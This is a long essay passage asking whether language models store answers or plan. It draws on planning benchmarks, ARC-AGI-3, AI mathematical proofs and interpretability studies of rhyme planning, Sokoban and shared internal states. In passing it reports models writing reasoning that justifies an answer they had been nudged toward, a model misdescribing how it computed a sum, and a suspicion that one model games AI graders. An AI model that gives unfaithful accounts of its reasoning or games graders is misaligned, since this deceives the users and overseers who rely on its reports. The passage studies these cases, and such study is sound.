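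Taxi routes allowed a more controlled test because the researchers chose the training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan's streets as a network of 4,580 intersections. They trained models on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 91 million random walks, which wander before reaching the destination, and a third on routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths.

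The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. It can't have recalled these routes whole, because no pair appeared in both training and testing. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

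| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on altered shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The training routes in the shortest-route set were about forty tokens long. With a 1 per cent chance of a forced detour at each turn, only about a third of rides that long would include at least one. Nearly a third of rides failed, so it seems that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

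These results fit Cunningham's theory fairly well. The model trained on shortest routes had never had to recover from a pointless turn, because shortest routes contain none, while random walks contain many. But the model that learned from random walks was also trained on about thirty times as many routes, so variety may not fully explain its success.

A model that fails on a detour may still have a map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map, on which the model sometimes lost track of its position. A model can also pass an easy test with almost no information about the task. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand discs. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because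 the columns are rarely full.

They also tested chatbots of the time, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully determined who sat where. Two different sets of clues can leave the same orders possible. For example, "B is in the middle seat" and "A is two seats away from C" each allow only the orders ABC and CBA. A solver that kept track of the possible orders would accept the same further clues in both cases. GPT-4 often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

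### Planning without familiar names

Newer models do much better on disguised planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight planning domains. Some had as many as 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the earlier tests, and some plans needed more than a thousand steps. The models could not run programs or use other tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then disguised the problems by replacing every meaningful name with a random string of characters.

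| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

The planner Scorpion Maidu won a section of the most recent international planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the problems used normal names, and only three fewer when they used random names. The planner had half an hour for each problem on an ordinary processor and typically needed only seconds, while the language models used far more computing power.

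In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognized a reworded problem from its structure, for instance identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban although every word had changed. This happened regularly in four domains and never in the other four. Yet with the rewording, Gemini solved seven fewer problems overall in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it didn't recognize. It may have recognized some problems without writing this down, but its success probably doesn't depend on remembering particular domains.

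Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the problems were disguised with random names, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. This is hard to explain as simply looking up an answer, though a model might also write more because it is trying one routine after another.

The test also has no human comparison. Cunningham's theory is about how much rarity hurts models compared with people, and most people would find a page of random strings confusing too. Even so, the disguise wiped out GPT-4.1's entire score but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6 per cent, and models have improved since then.

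### Games without instructions

Renamed problems still come with a full list of rules, but players have to discover the rules in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. To score 100 per cent, a model has to finish every level of every game with no more actions than a baseline set by people playing for the first time.

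The foundation tests models on unpublished games. Its standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves. An adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. Scores rose very quickly in both setups.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.51% | |
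| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the November scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is evidence against the claim that models generalize worse than people, at least in games of this kind.

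The gap between the setups also shows how a model's failures can be misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning, it solved all six levels, though nobody had taught it a new routine. Before the change, it kept losing track of what it had worked out, and an observer who saw only its moves might have concluded that it could only repeat familiar patterns.

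GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes its notes from one game, which recorded the level, a hub's orientation and the lengths of several mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had argued for years that such systems need explicit models of the world, and he called the result impressive. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

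Other systems make the search more explicit. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the system scored about 99 per cent on the public games without changes to the models' parameters, but people had supplied much of the method.

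*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. Its parameters don't change while it plays a test game. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Its reusable scripts are routines, but it wrote them during the game, much as the map robot might fill in a list of routes overnight.

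A defender of the lookup table theory can plausibly answer that a new game is made of familiar parts. Models have encountered many grids, keys and obstacles, and countless descriptions of people testing a guess and revising it. AI companies may also have trained them on similar games. But nobody had stored the rules of the hidden games, so what a model retrieves would be a way to find out the rules and use them.

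### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers an even clearer test for stored answers, since a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data. But it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AIChief recounts that the model had found solutions already in the published literature, so its work, though useful, was retrieval.

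Seven months later, another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says nobody had trained this general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies, so if it did search, it had learned to.

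In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved a problem about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. A model could not have recalled the whole proof, because nobody had published one. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been doing closely related work, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had taken its line of research from that work. Even if it had, the models would still have had to work out much of the proof.

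A model could still have combined known techniques, as human mathematicians usually do. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes a mathematician named Wood, who noticed that ideas very similar to those in an AI proof were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them. She thought that a human who knew of that work and failed to cite it would be committing malpractice. Her complaint suggests that the model retrieved important parts of its argument. But the literature did not explain how to combine those parts, and experts who could read it had failed to do so for decades.

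Solving the fluid problem also took a great deal of computation. According to Axios, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on it. A lookup table needs almost no computation to return an answer once someone has filled it in. The agents may have retrieved ideas thousands of times, but they also had to find out which ones were useful.

### Stock answers to altered puzzles

Chatbots used to get a simplified version of the farmer's river-crossing puzzle wrong. Around 2024, when asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat, they often gave a plan with several crossings, as though the wolf and the cabbage were still there. The farmer only had to row across with the goat. The models had apparently matched the question to the famous puzzle and filled in its template, like a driver who turns towards home out of habit when she means to go to the shop.

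Newer models have stock methods too. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and building the required stacks from scratch, instead of using the stacks already there. If a tower of a hundred blocks were in the right order except that the top two were swapped, four moves would fix it. The stock method would take 99 blocks down and put 99 back, which is 198 moves in all.

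This kind of misfire does less harm than the one with the goat, because the plan still works. The model can take everything apart and then build each stack from the bottom up. This method works for any arrangement of any number of blocks and needs no search. Chapman's block-copying program had the same advantage. Much of a model's success in Blocksworld could therefore come from one good routine, even with 477 blocks and random names. Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action.

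Some current failures don't fit the lookup table theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. People constantly ask models for things, so few tasks could be more common in training than interpreting a request. Mowshowitz suspects that the model is too good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If so, the problem comes from what training rewarded, and training on more requests would not necessarily help.

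### If models retrieve methods, is anything left of the theory?

Whether the evidence refutes Cunningham's theory depends on what counts as a sufficiently similar task. If similar tasks must have similar answers, the new proofs and the hidden games refute it. If they only need to call for similar methods, these results don't refute it, but it is hard to say what would, because someone could always point to an earlier problem that also required guessing, checking and trying again.

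He also allows tasks to be broken into common parts, which causes the same difficulty. Each step in the map robot's planning, such as adding up distances, is as common as multiplication. By this standard, even a planner succeeds by combining familiar tasks, so the theory no longer distinguishes a planner from a list of routines.

A model that retrieves a method can still work out its answer. The map robot stores its search program in memory, just as the list robot stores its eight rows, and retrieves it at the start of every run. It is still a planner because the program then compares routes that nobody has compared for it. Likewise, a language model that applies a learned search method is working out the means to its goal, unlike one that recalls an answer verbatim or fills in a template.

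The narrower claim that rarity hurts models more than people is still worth testing. A fair test would use tasks that people find equally hard but encounter at very different rates, and would check that nobody had trained the models on close copies. Chmess would work if researchers kept inventing new versions of its rules and gave human chess players the same time to adjust. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest so far because it has a human baseline, and the best models now beat it. Faisal reports that its successor, planned for early 2027, will test for an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

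It is much harder to tell recombining routines apart from searching. One way is to choose problems in which a sensible-looking step can cause trouble much later. Blocksworld is a poor choice because a player can always take the blocks down again. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a push that looks harmless can make the puzzle impossible twenty moves later. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with normal names and 14 with random ones, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini could have reached these scores by looking ahead to avoid the traps, or by relying on learned rules of thumb about corners and walls.

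## What has been found inside neural networks: stored answers, rules of thumb or plans?

Gemini's Sokoban scores don't show how it achieved them. Anyone who has a network's parameters can try to find out how it gets its results by recording every number it computes. These numbers have no labels, so the hard part is working out what they represent and what they do.

### Reading a state and changing it

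A language model keeps a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation, for each token in its text. In GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, each list has 2,880 numbers. The model has a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates the lists. In a step called attention, the model can add information from earlier tokens' lists to a later token's list.

A probe is a small separate program that tries to read some fact from an activation. Suppose someone could measure the voltages in the errand robot's memory but couldn't read its program. They could record the voltages on many runs, note whether the robot was fetching the cup, the kettle or the plate, and train a probe to predict the errand from the voltages alone. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score,

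score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *h*s are the numbers in the activation, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might work out the answer for itself.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and let the network continue its computation. They can set part of the activation to zero, replace it with an activation from another run, or add numbers that shift it in a chosen direction.

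The errand robot also shows why probes are not enough. Suppose it keeps a log of its errands that no other part of the program uses. A probe could read "cup" from the log as easily as from the goal entry. But the robot would still fetch the cup if the log were changed to "kettle", whereas changing the goal entry to "kettle" would send it to the stove.

To show that varied actions share a cause, researchers therefore need to change one state inside the network and see those actions shift toward a different goal. Showing that the network works out, as it runs, which actions would achieve a goal requires evidence that it predicts where its actions would lead, and that changing these predictions changes what it does.

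### From memorized sums to a method

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that replaced a table of answers with a method. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got nearly all of those right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After thousands more rounds of training, it learned to do the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

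Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treated each number as a position on a dial and gave every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of roughly

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

added up over five values of *k*. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. If *k* were 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. With *k* = 41 it scores −0.65. Combining several dials makes the right answer stand out. When the researchers removed the parts of the activation that carried these five patterns, the network could no longer add.

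Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained in the same year why a network switches from a memorized table to the dial method. Training often includes a penalty on large parameters. Memorizing each extra sum requires larger parameters, while the dial method needs parameters of the same size however many sums there are. Above a certain amount of data, the dial method therefore incurs a smaller penalty. They predicted that a network that had learned the method would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a small enough set of sums, and it did.

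Such a network works out its answers on the spot, but it doesn't choose means to an end, so it isn't an example of online means-end computation or of a common cause. It does show that ordinary training can produce a table and then a method, and that someone who tested only the training sums wouldn't notice the difference.

### A small table inside a larger sum

Large language models seem to add in a messier way. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that models such as Llama-3-8B rely on many rules of thumb. One group of neurons might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, and another when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, but each group raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer usually gets the highest total.

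Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often stand for something recognizable, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced which features strengthened which others, then checked the results by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish.

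When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the answer at around 92. Others handle the last digits. One of these acts like a row in a lookup table: it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates an answer ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. A table of last digits needs only 100 rows, or 55 if order doesn't matter, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000.

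The same row was also active in unexpected places, such as a list of academic references where the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal came out. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the answer became 1998.

This model computes sums from stored parts, so it is both looking things up and working things out. The row is also a common cause of answers in very different texts, much as Evans's second speaker has one state for a name that appears in ten sentences. But the answers share a fact about digits, and none of this involves a goal.

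Stored and computed answers can also exist side by side. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But they also found a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

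Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line and then choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

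When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and the earlier words in the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had made the word "like" more probable, because a comparison is a natural way to bring a rabbit into a line about hunger. The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. A poem about moonlight went on to describe a meadow's "verdant green". In another poem, the researchers added "rabbit" but the line ended with a timid hare.

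This is good evidence that the end of the line and the words leading up to it had a common cause, since changing one state changed both. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out, as it wrote, how to reach that ending. The model may have computed where different openings would lead, or "rabbit" may have triggered a learned pattern for comparisons, as the errand robot's goal entry triggers a row. The researchers also found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined.

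In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ask how common such planning is. They argue that being able to predict a model's later words from its activations doesn't show that the model is planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict, but it isn't planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal state causes a later word and also causes the model to write something earlier that prepares for that word.

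The word "an" provides a simple test of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family of models, the smallest ones always chose "a", while the version with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right. Suppressing the features that represent the coming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that "an accountant" is just a stored phrase, because models also choose "is" over "are" to agree with a number they haven't written yet, as in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be stored.

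The same models did little planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line made the models attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. Changing the rhyme features there could change the last word. But the new words leading up to it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so the models were doing little to prepare for it. This is roughly the improvisation that the Anthropic researchers had expected.

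Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*. In 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, they pushed the activation at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. A push towards words like "light" changed a line ending in "where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

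The disagreement may be partly a matter of degree, since a line can lean slightly towards a rhyme without the model having built the line around it. Where the model holds the information about the rhyme also matters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of models and found that the larger models had information about the coming rhyme at the line break. When they replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched to that rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on any of the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

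The information at the line break in those models is like the errand robot's log. A probe can read it, but the models don't rely on it to find the rhyme. In Gemma, five attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) accounted for most of the transfer of rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Whichever of the two places a model uses, the state there can be a common cause, provided that changing it changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it.

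### One state that answers many questions

The strongest evidence for widely shared states comes from newer Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a way to find these states. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which activation pattern, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. Only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at a time, and they often stand for things the model never writes. For example, when the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the "spider" pattern becomes active before the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered "6".

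The researchers then asked the model several questions about France, each time making the same edit, which replaced the model's internal pattern for France with its pattern for China. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that a single edit could not have changed all these answers if each question relied on a separate representation of the country. Similarly, a single edit to the errand robot's goal entry changes more than one of the robot's behaviors.

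The swap worked less consistently across a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers. It put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and it mostly failed where the original pattern was weak. Some concepts therefore seem to have a shared state, but others may not, or this method may not find it.

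Planned rhymes also appear among these patterns. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", a model was going to write about "the coming fight". When researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In another test, a model chose between A and B and was told that the result made it happy or sad. Patterns for "repeat" or "switch" appeared before it chose again, and exchanging them reversed the choice. These patterns concerned what to do next, although the model had only two options.

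The model often performed practised tasks without using the shared states. When a passage was in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in those states changed the language the model named and its example of a famous author, which went from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It could also break its lines at the right width without the line's length appearing in the shared states. The length did appear there when the model was asked for the first letter of the length, written as a word, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from F to S.

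The driver who talks to a passenger on her way home is a reasonable comparison. But the Spanish case is a problem for the strict form of the common-cause condition, which requires one state to explain all the acts. The model has at least two states concerned with the passage's language, and one can change without the other, so its fluent Spanish and its answers about Spanish don't share a single cause. Similarly, the woman who locks up the medicines and drives slowly might turn out to have a separate state behind each act.

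The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. According to Anthropic, the model still produced fluent text and picked facts out of passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it wrote worse rhyming poetry than a much smaller model.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence that a network can work out how to reach a goal as it runs comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Its training was model-free, and it learned from rewards with no built-in planner. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives it some time to compute.

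They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

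The routes also changed in a way that looks like a search. Several grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a direct route appeared, proved impossible and was replaced by a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation, the predicted routes became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network followed these routes by building levels with a short path and a long path to the same result. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and an arrow to the start of the long path. For comparison, they made similar changes with random patterns. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by taking the long path.

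| Layer changed | Player walks the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The network usually formed another plan and used it to solve the level. During training, the readable routes appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Model-free training can therefore produce a network that works like a planner, not just one that repeats actions that were rewarded.

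These experiments don't reveal a common cause. Bush and colleagues changed the network's route but not its goal, and the network had only ever had one goal, putting boxes on targets. It may have no state that corresponds to the map robot's destination. If so, nobody could give it a different goal by changing one thing, and it would be more like the robot with eight planners.

Evidence from chess is similar but less complete. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search, so that it proposed a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Changing the activation on the square where that later move would land also disrupted the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. This suggests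 that the network chose the first move partly because of the later one, which a table of positions and moves would not need to do. It is evidence of online computation over a short distance, but again nobody varied the goal.

A probe can also predict a network's future behavior when the network has not planned it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a network to find food and water in a large simulated landscape with predators. From its internal state, they could predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps later, which they regard as a strong sign of planning. But an animal that always visits the same feeding places in the same order would be just as predictable, so this result alone does not establish online computation or a common cause.

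### A language model in a maze

Language models that act step by step are harder to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move towards a goal through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and wrote out some reasoning before each move.

Just before this reasoning began, a probe could identify about 75 per cent of the squares correctly. The resulting map placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but showed many walls incorrectly. On one set of grids, a linear probe was only 39 per cent accurate, while a more powerful probe was 76 per cent accurate. This suggests that the information was not in a simple form, and that the more powerful probe may have worked out part of the map itself.

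On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the blurred, decoded map. That fits a system that pursues its goal with a poor map. But often two of the four possible moves lead towards a goal, so some of this agreement must be luck.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their probe predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in only 7 per cent of cases, though guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent. The map became harder to decode after the reasoning. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the grid and a vague idea of the route, and to end with a decision about one move.

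It isn't clear whether the model uses this picture. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This affected its moves only when they changed all the layers at once, which is much like giving the model another grid to read. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The map and the plan might be spread across many layers, or they might be another log. For now, the results are compatible with both online computation and a common cause, but they don't establish either.

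### A lookup table made of circuits?

Findings like the row for 6 and 9 have revived the idea that a language model is a giant lookup table. In this version, the table's entries are small circuits rather than answers. Each circuit is a group of connected parts that does one limited job, and the model packs an enormous number of them into the same parameters. Circuits can use one another's results, but each is shallow, because information passes through only a fixed number of layers before the model chooses a token. An equally shallow process selects the circuits that suit the problem. Such a model could be very capable without searching for anything. It would tend to try one familiar strategy after another, and would rarely use its failures to build a long plan.

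One argument for this view is that a model can carry very little from one token to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, which seems far too little to keep track of a serious search.

The model also carries over its internal states, because attention lets later positions use what earlier ones computed, not just the tokens that came out. For example, the model chose "rabbit" at the line break and used that choice while writing six other words, before anything in the text mentioned a rabbit.

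The number of layers limits this, however. A layer can only use what lower layers have produced, at its own position or earlier ones. Something that first appears in layer 60 can affect layer 61 at a later position, but not layer 10. A 100-layer model therefore can't run a chain of dependent steps longer than 100 layers unless it writes something down. It can do many things in parallel, so it might compare several short routes at once, but it can't fit in a search where each of 300 steps depends on the one before.

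The point about depth is sound for what a model does between tokens, but it doesn't rule out planning there. Leela's network also makes a single pass, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second Sokoban network, of a type that normally has no loops. Calling the model a table doesn't rule out a common cause either. The errand robot looks up every route it takes, yet it still has a goal entry. The swaps between France and China suggest that many of a language model's circuits read from shared states in a similar way.

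### Searching on the page

A model can get past the limit on depth by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can pass a result through as many as 100,000 layers in sequence. The text also serves as a memory that the model can consult later.

A collection of shallow circuits can therefore carry out a deep search in simple steps if it has somewhere to keep notes. In the puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, a model could write that it will take the wolf first, notice that the goat would eat the cabbage, cross that out and try the goat. At each step it only has to list the possible crossings, check whether anything gets eaten and avoid arrangements it has already written down. It could do each of these with a stored routine, but together they amount to online means-end computation, because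 the model predicts where its actions would lead before it chooses one.

This may also explain the maze results. If the model planned in the text, its activations at the end would only need to hold the next move.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than training a probe, but it carries the same risk. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but its features had computed the sum quite differently. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote reasoning to justify the answer they had already chosen.

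Researchers can again intervene, this time to test whether a model uses its written reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Where they change, the model is using the search it writes out to reach its answer, and where they don't, the text is only a record.

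In an agent loop, a model acts, receives the result and then chooses its next action. If a door is shut, that result is added to the model's text, and the model can try another door. This lets the model handle a wider range of situations, but it isn't necessarily planning, since the robot that tries its doors in a fixed order does something similar. Trial and error also works badly when mistakes are permanent, such as pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban.

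A loop also keeps the user's instruction in the text that the model reads before every act. The instruction is therefore an obvious candidate for a common cause of those acts, and anyone can test this by changing it and seeing whether all the later acts change too. But other things in the text can draw the model away from the instruction. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some of their mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games that keys mean progress.

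## Does a language model that draws on learned routines want anything?

Programmers now hand whole jobs to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and see the results. Suppose a programmer asks one to make a project's test suite pass. A test suite is a collection of small checks, such as whether a calendar program turns "3 May" into the right date. The agent runs the tests, but they stop with an error because the project relies on a package of ready-made code that is missing. The agent tries to install the package from the usual public index, which no longer has it, and then from another source, which doesn't respond. It then finds the two functions the project uses from the package, writes replacements for them and reruns the tests, which pass.

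The natural description is that the agent wanted the tests to pass and tried one means after another, as Romeo would try the wall and then the gate. A rival description is that training left the model with the routine "when blocked, try an alternative". The first error message triggers this routine, and the error message from the first alternative triggers it again. Missing packages are so common in programming that the model could have learned every step as a stock response.

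### Changing the obstacle and withdrawing the goal

Deciding between these descriptions requires a new obstacle that makes the routine's usual move the wrong one. Taking away a different package wouldn't do this, because the routine covers that too. Suppose the company's server locks the test database for ten minutes whenever anyone tries to install something. The error message doesn't mention this, but the agent could work it out from a log. Each new attempt to install something stops the tests from passing, much as pecking cancelled the pigeon's food. An agent that wants the tests to pass and understands the log will wait, while one that has only the routine will try source after source and keep the database locked.

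An agent that fails this test might still have the goal but not have understood the log. Arghal and colleagues raise this problem for behavioural tests in general, since an agent can fail consistently because its ability is limited.

The programmer could also withdraw the goal by writing, just after the second source fails, that the company has scrapped the project and the tests no longer matter. Whether an agent with a goal would then stop depends on the goal. It will stop if it wants to do what the user asks, but it has no reason to stop if it wants the tests to pass for their own sake. In that case we would expect it to carry on, just as we would if it were only following a routine.

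A better test makes the work unnecessary without changing the goal. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies a test of this kind, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), to language models. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is already guaranteed. In one example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 says something different when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, then it intended to get the user to call one. The coding agent could be tested in the same way by having a colleague install the missing package and get the tests passing while the agent is still writing its substitute.

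| What changes midway | Wants the tests to pass | Wants to do what the user asks | Has only the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt to install something locks the database | waits | waits | keeps trying sources |
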